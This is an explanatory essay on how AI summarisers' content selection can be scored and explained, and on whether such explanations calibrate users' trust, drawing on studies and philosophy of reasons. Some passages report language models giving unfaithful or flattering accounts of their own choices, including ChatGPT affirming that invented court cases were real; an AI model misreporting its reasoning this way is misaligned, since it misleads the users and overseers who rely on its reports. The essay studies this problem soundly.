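# Explaining why an AI summariser selected its content, and whether users then trust it appropriately

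## What counts as explaining a selection, and what counts as well-placed trust?

An AI summariser is a large language model (a program that learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it) used to shorten a long document, mostly by leaving things out. Choosing which points to include is called content selection, which *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as "picking the most salient pieces of information for inclusion in a summary". Many summarisers can also produce a sentence or two about why they chose those points, and some interfaces add links back to the source or lists of what the summary lacks. All of these are selection explanations, meaning anything on the screen that accounts for why the summary contains what it does.

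Researchers don't yet know whether such explanations help people use summaries whose content was well selected and doubt the others, or just make people more confident in all of them. To find out, an experimenter needs a way to score a selection and a measure that rises only when trust is well placed, both of which are harder to devise than they sound.

Suppose a city tries out a new bus scheme and publishes a report with ten findings. A summariser keeps four, including a rise in ridership, and leaves out the complaints of disabled passengers. When a user asks about the choice, the summariser replies, "I included the rise in ridership because it is the report's most important finding."

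### True sentences, missing point

A fact-checker could confirm every sentence of the bus summary against the report, and a councillor who has to vote on extending the scheme would still not know that disabled passengers had complained about it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that omissions are harder to check than false claims because a missing fact leaves nothing in the output to inspect. The missing fact is in the source, among the other things the summariser left out, most of them rightly.

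The best counts of omissions in AI summaries come from medicine. Clinicians who reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations (statements that the record does not support), according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), as cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026). *OmitEHR* also cites an evaluation of emergency-department summaries written by GPT-4, an older model, in which the gap was narrower, with omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Outside medicine, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and machine summaries across several domains and found the human ones still ahead on both informativeness and faithfulness. These are scored separately because a summary can leave out important information without saying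 anything false.

Language models that check summaries also tend to miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one copy containing a single error, and had language models score them against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the judges' success at scoring the flawed note lower ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions did little. It helped more to list the facts established by the transcript and have the judge look for them one at a time, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

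A clinical note has a fixed job, though, and a hospital can say roughly what belongs in it. Fox and colleagues' benchmark tests whether facts from the consultation appear in the note, but they grant that a concise note can legitimately leave some out. The bus summary likewise had to omit six of the ten findings to be short. So counting missing facts isn't enough to score a selection; someone also has to decide which omissions matter.

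### Scoring a selection

Lin and colleagues split the job into judging salience (whether a sentence in the source belongs in a summary) and coverage (whether the summary already includes its content). This split is useful well beyond hospitals. Their program ranks all the sentences in a patient's record by predicted salience, keeps the top 100, checks each against the summary, and flags the ones with no coverage as candidate omissions.

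Coverage is the easier half, at least for people. Two clinicians sorted 300 source sentences by whether a summary stated them directly, reflected them indirectly or left them out, and agreed on 81% of them. In one automatic method, Karkehabadi and colleagues swap one fact in the source for a plausible alternative ("three quarters" of schools becomes "two thirds") and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should drop more if the summary contains the fact. On 80 matched pairs, the method separated covering from omitting summaries with a score of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. The best rival method that used only the text scored 0.640. Much of the signal came from wording, however. After an adjustment for harmless paraphrases of the source, a simpler one-swap version scored 0.591 to 0.624.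 The method also needs somebody to supply the fact, and it doesn't measure whether the fact belonged in the summary.

Competent readers disagree about which content is important. Two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions flagged by Lin and colleagues' program. Both considered 71 clinically meaningful, neither considered 109 meaningful, and they disagreed on the other 70. A model had already ranked all these sentences as important, so hard cases were perhaps over-represented. But experts also disagreed in a quite different study, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, in which 18 of them rated on a 5-point scale how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. The average correlation between two experts' rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.60 for meeting transcripts, 0.46 for abstracts of medical trials, 0.26 for related-work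 sections in computational linguistics and 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics.

One of the astrophysics questions asked what broader field a study contributes to. Two of the five raters gave it the lowest mark, and one reason given was that experts would fill in the context themselves. Another rater gave it a 4 because context is important. These raters have different readers in mind, and neither view is mistaken. If a transport accountant and a disability organisation each marked up the bus report's ten findings, they would differ for the same reason.

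A written rubric helps graders agree on what is important. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, the models agreed at a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a rubric, two graders reached 0.662, but the graders and the items also differed between the two runs, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the rubric. Human graders also did well with it. In two sittings, a physician and an independent clinician matched the existing grades on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade off. However, whoever writes the rubric has already decided part of what matters before the grading begins.

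The other approach is to infer what people consider important from what they include in their own summaries, rather than asking them. An example is the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004. As *QAPyramid* (2024) describes it, experts break human-written summaries into small units of content, and annotators then check whether each unit appears in the machine's summary. The method uses several human summaries because it assumes that no single best summary exists. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it (*Artemis*, 2020). *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) similarly scores each person or thing mentioned in a text from 0 to 5, according to how many of five summaries include it. The reasoning is that one summariser's odd choice is unlikely to recur in the other four. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) extends the idea from entities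 to whole propositions, which are closer to what a "finding" is.

Suppose five readers each write a four-finding summary of the bus report. All five include ridership, four include the disabled passengers' complaints, and two other findings get three mentions each. The remaining five mentions are scattered across other findings. The machine's summary includes ridership, the two findings with three mentions, and one finding that a single reader chose, so it collects 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 12 points. The best possible set of four would collect 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 15, so the summary scores 12/15, or 0.8. That score seems respectable, but the summary leaves out the complaints, which four of the five readers included, in favour of a finding that only one reader chose. This kind of error is why *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) says a summary should contain "all and only important information".

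Errors in the human summaries carry over into scores like this. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. The scores also depend on who the five readers are. If all five were accountants, only one might have mentioned the complaints. Many documents will still have some points that nearly every reader would keep and others that almost none would, and an experiment can be built from those. But saying that a summary selected well only means that it selected well for these readers and this purpose.

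### Kinds of selection explanation

A stated reason gives an argument for including a particular point, as the ridership sentence does. A stated criterion is a general rule, such as "findings that affect the most passengers come first", which the model may or may not have followed. A source link takes the user from a sentence in the summary to the source passage it is based on. A highlight of model attention colours the parts of the source that the model weighted most heavily as it wrote. A display of omissions lists points in the source that the summary leaves out.

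Real interfaces mix these. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, tested two ways of linking an answer to its source, numbered references and coloured passages, and treat both as forms of explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared retrieved passages with explanations written by a language model, as aids for people checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles. Fewer interfaces show what a summary omits. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, present a prototype in which a language model extracts key facts from a witness's testimony and marks each as fully present in the summary (2), partly present (1) or missing (0). The prototype shows the lawyer the partly present and missing facts, each with a link to the page and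 line, and the lawyer decides which to add.

Most of these aids were made for checking accuracy, and some are more useful than others for judging selection. A source link on the ridership sentence lets the councillor confirm that ridership rose. It doesn't help her judge whether ridership deserved its place ahead of the complaints, because the complaints have no sentence in the summary and therefore no link. A stated criterion helps somewhat more. If she reads that findings affecting the most passengers come first, she can guess that small groups' concerns may have been left out. A display of omissions shows her the complaints directly, provided that the list of key facts behind it includes them.

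### Trust, reliance and forty summaries

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress this difference in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, because either can occur without the other. One person may report high trust in a system that happens to agree with her, and another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated moderately (0.425) with their tendency to follow its recommendations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on a model's written-out reasoning, accordingly measures separately whether people spot an error, whether they agree with the verdict, and how far they say they would trust the system.

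Even behaviour is ambiguous if it is measured only by how often people accept an AI's answers. Irons and colleagues measured reliance as the rate at which participants accepted AI-generated answers, about 30% of which were deliberately wrong. A participant who accepts 70% of these answers may have caught every error, or may have accepted answers at random, in which case she would be right about 58% of the time. Irons and colleagues also report accuracy, which distinguishes the two cases.

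What researchers are after goes by several names. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Lee and See coined "trust calibration" for the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. A common definition of appropriate reliance, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports while noting that the literature has not settled on one, is that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Accepting bad output is over-reliance, and rejecting good output is under-reliance. It helps to pull two quantities out of this cluster. Discrimination is how much more often a user accepts good outputs than bad ones:

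discrimination = (good accepted ÷ all good) − (bad accepted ÷ all bad)

The calibration gap compares how much the user believes with how much she ought to:

calibration gap = mean confidence that the output is good − actual share of outputs that are good

Another invented example has 40 summaries, 20 with well-chosen content and 20 with poorly chosen content. A user accepts a summary by using it without going back to the source. Users see the summaries with no explanation, with explanation A, or with explanation B.

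| | Good accepted (of 20) | Bad accepted (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 40) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14 | 10 | 14 + 10 = 24 | 70% − 50% = 20 points |
| Explanation A | 18 | 14 | 18 + 6 = 24 | 90% − 70% = 20 points |
| Explanation B | 16 | 5 | 16 + 15 = 31 | 80% − 25% = 55 points |

A judgement is correct when the user accepts a good summary or rejects a bad one. With explanation A, users accept four more good summaries and four more bad ones, which raises acceptance from 24 to 32 but leaves the number of correct judgements unchanged. Users would presumably still report more trust in the summariser on a questionnaire. Explanation B helps users tell good summaries from bad, but it lowers acceptance slightly, to 21, so a designer who measured only uptake would count it a failure.

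When there are equal numbers of good and bad summaries, correct judgements and discrimination rise and fall together. Both measures are needed because real summarisers are not wrong exactly half the time. Suppose the acceptance rates stay the same, but 360 out of 400 summaries select well. Users now judge 272 correctly with no explanation, 336 with A and 318 with B. Accuracy is higher with A than with B, and a user who accepted every summary would do better still, with 360 correct. Yet users accept 28 of the 40 bad summaries with A and only 10 with B. If instead only 40 of the 400 select well, A reduces the number of correct judgements from 208 to 144. So an experiment that reports accuracy alone may be measuring the quality of the AI as much as the judgement of its users. Raees and Papangelis found that accuracy of the final decision was the most common metric in their sample, used in 16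 of the 22 studies.

(None of this proves that blanket trust is foolish. If the summariser is nearly always good and a missed point costs little, explanation A might well be the better product. But the credit then belongs to the summariser.)

Psychologists who study detection draw a similar line between sensitivity, which is how well a person separates signal from noise, and bias, which is how ready she is to call something a signal. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) brings the pair to explanations in recommender systems. The usual index of sensitivity, d′, is also the one in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), where people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones:

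d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of good summaries the user accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of bad ones she accepts, and z converts a proportion into its position on the bell curve. The three conditions come out at 0.52, 0.76 and 1.52. B is still well ahead, but A now looks like a small improvement, because a 20-point difference raises d′ more near the top of the scale than in the middle. With only 40 judgements, a difference of that size could easily be noise, but it is still a reason to look at the two acceptance rates before relying on any single index built from them.

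Something close to explanation A appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input, adding natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and people overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right from wrong. The experiment tested advice on a decision with a known correct answer, so it bears on content selection only by analogy.

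Calculating the calibration gap requires a numerical measure of confidence. Suppose users estimate how likely each summary's selection is to be good, and their average estimate equals their acceptance rate. Half the summaries are good, so the gap is 60% − 50% = 10 points with no explanation, 30 points with A and 2.5 points with B. *CRiDiT* (2026) uses a similar signed difference to monitor trust while a system is running. It classes a user as over-trusting if the difference is above a set threshold, under-trusting if it is below the negative of that threshold, and well calibrated in between. With a threshold of 15 points, only the gap with A would count as over-trust.

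Calibrated trust in the full sense, high where the output is good and low where it is bad, requires both a small gap and discrimination, the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. Suppose half of the 40 summaries are good. A user who says "50%" for all of them has a gap of zero but no idea which ones are good. Another user says 95% for every good summary and 85% for every bad one. Her average is 90%, so her gap is 40 points, but she has ranked every good summary above every bad one and only needs to be stricter overall. If an explanation can provide only one of the two, discrimination is probably worth more, since users can learn a summariser's average quality from its track record but must judge each new summary on its own.

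Selections are hard to score, so some of the labels on the 20 good and 20 bad summaries may be wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, at random in both groups, explanation B's 55 points shrink to a measured 44, and if one in four is wrong they shrink to 27.5, even though users behaved no differently. Studies of selection will therefore tend to understate discrimination more than studies of factual errors, where labels are more reliable, so a null result on selection is slightly weaker evidence that users cannot tell good summaries from bad.

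*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreeing with an AI only approximates relying on it, because the person may have thought the same thing anyway. The usual remedy is to have people decide first, show them the advice, and let them revise; 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a sequence. The experimenter can then count how often people switched when they started out wrong and the AI was right, and how often they held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong. This design suits summaries badly. A councillor reads the summary of the bus trial because she has no time for the report, so she has no first selection of her own to revise. An experimenter can make her read the report beforehand, but then she already knows about the disabled passengers, and can judge the summary much more easily than she could in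 her normal work with only the explanation to help her.

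## Is describing how a selection was made the same as giving the reasons for it?

The councillor has only one sentence from the summariser to go on: "I included the rise in ridership because it is the report's most important finding." Freitag's *Reasons and 'because'* distinguishes two uses of "because". In the explanatory use, a speaker offers a supposed fact as the explanation for something, as in "the road flooded because the river rose". In the reason-giving use, the speaker expresses the belief she acted on, so "I took an umbrella because it was raining" gives her reason even if the drops came from a neighbour watering his balcony. The councillor can't tell which use the summariser's sentence is, or whether a language model can give reasons at all.

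Philosophers also distinguish a motivating reason, the consideration someone acted on, from a justifying reason (usually called "normative"), which actually counts in favour of the act. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a person who eats spinach because she thinks it is a good source of iron. Spinach isn't, so her motivating reason is mistaken, but the fact that vegetables are healthy still counts in favour of eating it. Logins, in *Normative Reasons*, treats justifying reasons as answers to the question "Why should I do this?" That question can be answered without knowing what the eater was thinking. *Explaining Reasons* denies that the word "reason" is ambiguous and analyses justifying reasons as explanations of why an act would be good, but that is still a different question from why the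 act happened.

### Five answers to one question

When the councillor asks why ridership is in the summary, she might learn any of at least five things, and each can hold when the other four don't. Every row of the table except the one for the justifying reason describes a case in which the council already has the ridership figures and doesn't need them again.

| Answer | A case where it holds and the others don't | What she may conclude |
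|---|---|---|
| Computation: the network gave these words some probability, and a random draw picked them | The chance was one in twenty, and on a second run ridership disappears | Nothing about merit; she could run the program several times |
| Counterfactual cause: it stood in the first paragraph, and the model would otherwise have dropped it | The model keeps whatever comes first | Findings near the end of a report may be missing, so she should look there |
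| Motivating reason: it shows that the scheme pays for itself | The model did weigh the finding this way, but the new passengers travelled free | How the model is likely to treat similar reports, and whether its priorities match hers |
| Justifying reason: councillors need it in order to vote | They do need it, but the model kept it only because it contained a percentage | This inclusion is right; the other three findings and the next summary may not be |
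| Developer's instruction: always report usage figures | The figures stood on the last page, and the model kept them because of the instruction | She can rely on it as far as the developer's aims match hers, and she knows whom to complain to |

Every output comes from some computation, so there is always an answer to how a selection was made. An account of that computation can still be false, as when a heat map highlights a paragraph that did not affect the output. The row for the motivating reason applies only if a model can have such a reason, which is the main point in dispute below.

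*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) sorts explanations by the interventions they are useful for, and argues that no category can subsume the others, even where one depends on another. In the bus case, for example, an engineer who wants to repair the summariser needs to know how it computes its output. The council's clerk, who can only rearrange the report, benefits more from knowing that the summariser keeps first paragraphs. Neither explanation would help the councillor defend the summary's contents to a constituent.

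None of the five gives her the probability that the selection is good. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* points out that many explanation methods aren't designed to show how likely an output is to be correct, and can help only indirectly, by letting a person make better use of the information she has. The councillor knows a lot about bus policy and nothing about neural networks, so she can use a justifying reason more easily than a computation, but she also learns least about the summariser from it.

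The questions are easy to confuse. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy", and observes that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble distinguishing causes inside a model from causes in the world. The councillor may make the same mistake with the ridership sentence, taking a fair answer to "why does ridership matter?" as an answer to "why did the system pick it?".

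### Zerilli: beliefs and goals that predict

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, thinks that an explanation can leave out nearly all of the computation and still be good enough to judge a decision by. When a council bans tall buildings, nobody asks for scans of the members' brains. It is enough to know what they believed the ban would do and what they wanted to protect. Zerilli borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating a system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires and seeing whether this predicts what it does. It works for chess computers, whose next move one can often guess by assuming that they know the rules and want to win. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

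1. Short explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are usually good enough for judging human decisions.
2. A machine that does a human's job should meet the human standard, unless something about the machine calls for another.
3. For many machine decisions, an explanation can cite something that plays the part of a belief or a goal, and can predict the machine's outputs well above chance.
4. So such explanations are often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified, even if they idealise what went on inside.

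Zerilli claims that something in a machine can play the same role in interpretation as a belief, not that machines literally have beliefs. One of his examples is a network that classified photographs of wolves and huskies. Researchers examined it with LIME, which varies the input around a single case and fits a simple model to the results, and found that the network was relying on snow in the background. This can be stated as the belief that snow indicates a wolf. The belief is short and predicts the network's behaviour, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that it is a bad reason for the classification. Complicated systems can also be simple to predict. Zerilli cites a risk-assessment tool from American criminal justice that takes in 137 variables, but researchers could predict its scores from little more than a person's age and number of previous convictions.

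Summarisers give a reason to doubt the third premise. Suppose a summariser always keeps the finding in a report's first paragraph, and that in 90 reports out of 100 the writers put their most important finding there. The explanation "it keeps the most important finding" is then correct for 90 of the summaries, far better than chance. But it is wrong for the other ten, which are the bad summaries. A user who believed the explanation would accept all 90 good summaries and all ten bad ones, so her discrimination would be (90 ÷ 90) − (10 ÷ 10) = 0. The explanation usually describes the summariser's behaviour correctly, but it does not help her tell good selections from bad ones.

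Zerilli considers a related case, in which an explanation of a reoffending score cites race although the model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading, but valuable as long as it predicts the scores. That standard seems too lenient for summaries, because users most need help when important content lacks the usual signs of importance, or unimportant content has them. An explanation should have to pass a test on those cases. For example, an experimenter could move the ridership finding to the last page and check whether the summary still includes it.

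The conclusion is also more limited than it looks. A "justifying explanation" in Zerilli's sense only purports to justify, and whoever receives it must know enough about the field to judge it. Some correlations are baffling until someone finds a deeper explanation. For example, one model linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Zerilli also allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would do just as well if it were equally short and predictive. This concession becomes important when Graff joins the dispute.

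### Baum and colleagues: reasons for the person who must answer

Baum and colleagues argue that someone should be answerable for decisions that can wrong people, and that a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the descriptions that matter. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert uses a hiring system that leaves a Black applicant, April, out of its top three. If Herbert follows the system, he knows that he is rejecting April, but not whether he is discriminating against her.

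In one version of the story, Herbert had already put the applicant in his own top three, for good but inconclusive reasons. The system may disagree because it is biased, or because it has detected that applicants with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't weigh the system's reasons against his own, so his decision is arbitrary either way. Even if such disagreements are rare, a system that helps only when it agrees with Herbert hardly helps at all.

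The councillor is in a worse position. If she votes to extend the scheme, she may be supporting a service that shuts out disabled passengers, and she has no initial judgement of her own that could conflict with the summary and put her on guard. Baum and colleagues say Herbert might grow suspicious even without a prior disagreement if the hiring system's explanation cited April's university, hobbies and zip code, because these can stand in for race. Similarly, a councillor told that "findings that affect the most passengers come first" might wonder about small groups, but she would have no reason for suspicion if told only that "it is the report's most important finding".

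A counterfactual can leave the reason for a decision unclear. In a further variant, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended her without the bribe. The bribe might have counted against her, or it might only have cancelled the credit she would otherwise get for Yale. Herbert may agree with one of these reasons and not the other. In the bus example, a similar counterfactual would be "had a tenth of passengers complained, the complaints would be in the summary". The summariser may have treated a small number of complaints as weak evidence, which the councillor could accept, or treated a small group as unimportant, which she might not accept.

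For Baum and colleagues, a reason explanation must identify information that actually contributed to the output, state whether each piece counted for it, counted against it or modified another reason, and give the strength of each. It may leave out minor considerations but may not make any up. They admit that a neural network may have no decision process of the right kind, or one that people cannot access or understand, and they suggest building a simpler stand-in that behaves like it on similar inputs. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is less hopeful, arguing that explanations that would satisfy the moral motives for wanting them are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. The ridership sentence falls well short of Baum and colleagues' standard because it gives one consideration without its weight, and nothing guarantees that the consideration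 played any part in the selection.

### Graff's objection, and a reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects an idea shared by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits the methods researchers use to explain "black-box" models, whose workings people can't follow.

- On causal or dispositional theories, a reason explanation cites inner states that bring about an act or incline the agent towards it. But acting for a reason also involves taking something to count in favour of the act, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
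- On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's own point of view. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions about the decision-maker's values accurately, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

Graff concludes that these methods are better thought of as giving other types of explanation, such as causal ones, and that calling their results reasons risks false expectations and possibly over-reliance. Suppose the councillor asks why ridership should matter more than access for disabled passengers. A human clerk could answer from her view of what a bus service is for, and the councillor could dispute that view, but there is no such view behind a heat map.

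Baum and colleagues' "functional picture" of reasons offers the start of a reply. They count information as a motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, and don't require the system to be aware of anything. Graff can fairly object that this changes the subject, since plenty of causes play a role in determining outputs. The reply therefore has to show that describing a selection in terms of reasons tells us something that a list of causes doesn't. It doesn't in the wolf case, where "The network answers 'wolf' when there is snow" tells users everything they need, and describing this as a belief changes only the wording.

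A summariser might be different. Suppose an experimenter edits the bus report many times. She moves ridership to the last page, and it stays in the summary. She cuts the rise from 20% to 0.2%, and it drops out. She states that the reader is a disability organisation, and the complaints replace ridership. The rule "it keeps what would matter most to this reader" predicts all of these results, and no short list of positions or keywords does. If that pattern held up, the shortest accurate description of how the selection depends on the source would refer to considerations and a purpose. The purpose would come from the user's request, which would partly supply the recognisable concerns Graff asks for.

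The reply is sound but limited. It justifies talk of reasons only after such tests, for a particular model and kind of text, and a user who reads one sentence on a screen hasn't seen them. It also doesn't show that the model finds anything worthwhile, so the question about access may still have no accurate answer. And Graff could accept the whole pattern but call it a causal explanation, which Zerilli's concession would allow. They would then disagree mostly about how the word "reason" affects users, which takes experiments to settle. Until then, "this summariser tends to keep what affects most passengers" seems safer to show users than "I included this because...", provided that someone has checked that it's true.

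### When the model writes its own explanation

LIME and similar methods examine a model from outside, whereas the summariser itself wrote the ridership sentence. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, sees no advantage in this. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and produces the explanation word by word, as it did the summary, without inspecting the weights and activations behind the summary. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they stand outside the output they are about, and contrasts them with "mechanismal" explanations, which draw on facts about the model's structure, training data or processing. Asking for the summary and the explanation in a single request may change the wording of both, but in his view the explanation is no better grounded.

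Sarkar gives the cautionary example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were.

The argument assumes that a model has no access to information about its own earlier processing, which is an empirical question. Even if the assumption is correct, it shows only that the explanation isn't guaranteed to be true, and it might still happen to be. The order of the text also matters. If the summariser writes "findings that affect the most passengers come first" before the summary, that criterion becomes part of the text it continues from and can influence the selection, though the model won't necessarily follow it.

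An exoplanation can also be a good justifying reason. Sarkar recommends that a system asked to explain itself first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its output. For the bus summary, the system would argue both for including ridership and for using the space on something else. A councillor who read both arguments would learn nothing about the summariser, but they would prompt her to think about what she needs.

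### Are people any less opaque?

Zerilli's comparison with human decision-makers is appealing because people are often wrong about why they did things. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Zerilli sees no basis for thinking that a machine's "reasons" are worse guides to its behaviour than human reasons are to ours. If he is right, a council that accepts a clerk's reasons for her summary would have little reason to hold a machine to a higher standard. He adds that the systems he discusses are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. But those systems are classifiers, whereas a language model has learned from a great deal of human self-justification and can produce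 a flattering account without any motive to deceive.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters offers a different answer that doesn't require people to have good insight into themselves. He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they often go on to regulate themselves so that their later thinking and conduct confirm it. A clerk who says she puts findings affecting the most passengers first can be criticised if she does otherwise next month, so her statement helps others predict her behaviour even if it poorly described what she did this time. Follow-up work on choice blindness fits this argument, since people who had defended a face they never chose tended to pick it when they saw the pair again. Peters says AI explanation systems lack this self-regulation, so AI that gives reasons may mislead people by triggering an expectation that humans who give reasons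 generally meet.

The argument is limited for both the clerk and the summariser. It helps with the clerk's future summaries but not with the one the councillor already has. Peters also has in mind a separate program that explains a decision model without influencing it, whereas a summariser's stated reason stays in the conversation and can affect what the model writes next. If the councillor replies that access matters more to her than headcount, the next summary may well change. But the reason won't affect a new conversation unless somebody saves it as an instruction, and then the commitment is the developer's or the user's.

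Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies a stricter standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Under this standard, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments, loses entitlement to them when they conflict with something else they have said, and is bound by how they repair the conflict. A summariser that changes its criterion when challenged and ignores the change in its next report doesn't meet this standard. A human clerk might also fail to meet it, but her colleagues could hold her responsible for the failure.

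### Justification without a motive

Perhaps users can do without knowing what moved the summariser. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that an effective explanation has to supply motivating reasons, and that methods such as LIME promise these but deliver justifying reasons at most. The simple model that LIME builds to explain why Steve didn't get a loan would have different coefficients for Stacey, so it rationalises one decision and doesn't lay open how the system works. (The wolf case fits awkwardly here. Snow is no justification for calling an animal a wolf, and LIME was useful because it found a bad ground that the network did depend on.)

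They propose asking instead whether a system is justifiable. On the account they find most promising, this means there is an acceptable ethical case for how its expected benefits and harms fall on people. If the system is also reliable, people can trust it without an explanation, as they trust paracetamol even though scientists still don't fully understand how it works. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) takes a compatible view of AI in science, arguing that explainable AI can supply public reasons that justify opaque outputs, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is also inevitable in research done entirely by humans.

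For summaries, this shifts attention from the ridership sentence to the policy behind many summaries. A summariser that always favours findings about the majority would leave disabled passengers out of one report after another, and explaining why it included any one sentence would not reveal this. But medicines earn trust through clinical trials, which need an agreed measure of success, and competent readers disagree about what belongs in a summary. Babic and colleagues also defend trust, not calibrated trust. They describe an organ-allocation program that is transparent and fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They note that understanding the program would lower people's trust, and take this as evidence that understanding isn't sufficient for trust. By the standard of calibrated trust, describing the mechanism would succeed, because it would expose a flaw and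 lower trust accordingly.

Their best analogy is an appeals judge, who asks only whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were errors, not what the trial judge's true motives were. But the appeals judge has the trial record. To review "it is the report's most important finding" in the same way, the councillor would need to read the other nine findings, which she was using the summariser to avoid.

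Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability in situations like this. Their research note, which draws on their own experience and earlier literature, lists several ways an explanation can fail. It can be unfaithful to the model, irrelevant to the user, unstable from one run to the next, or incoherent, or it can reveal private information. The councillor would notice incoherence and could discover instability by asking twice, but she can't detect unfaithfulness from the sentence alone. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model. The ridership sentence fits very well because most councillors already expect ridership to matter, but it would fit just as well if the summariser had kept the finding only because it came first.

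## Can a language model report why it selected something?

The councillor has no time to run experiments on the summariser and would rather ask it why it kept the ridership finding. The usefulness of its answer depends on how closely a model's statements about importance match what it keeps when it summarises. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* is the closest test of this. It compares what 13 models keep in their summaries with their answers when asked what is important.

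### What models keep and what they call important

The measurement is based on the idea that a summariser short of space drops the least important information first. The researchers had the models summarise each document in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, five times at each length. To track which information survived, they had GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and write questions that most documents of that kind would answer, such as what the main outcome of a clinical trial was. After merging duplicates, they had 10 to 21 questions for each kind of document.

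A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims, and a checking program tested which of these claims each summary supported:

score = claims in the answer that the summary supports ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose the full answer to "What happened to ridership?" makes four claims: it rose, by 20%, within a year, and mostly at weekends. A 50-word summary that mentions only a 20% rise supports two of them, so it scores 0.5. Averaging these scores over many documents shows how much of each kind of information a model keeps at each summary length.

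The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics and 90 meeting transcripts. The researchers chose these unusual tasks because the models had probably seen few such summaries in training. The models ranged from OLMo, a small open model, to GPT-4o, and all date from 2023 or 2024.

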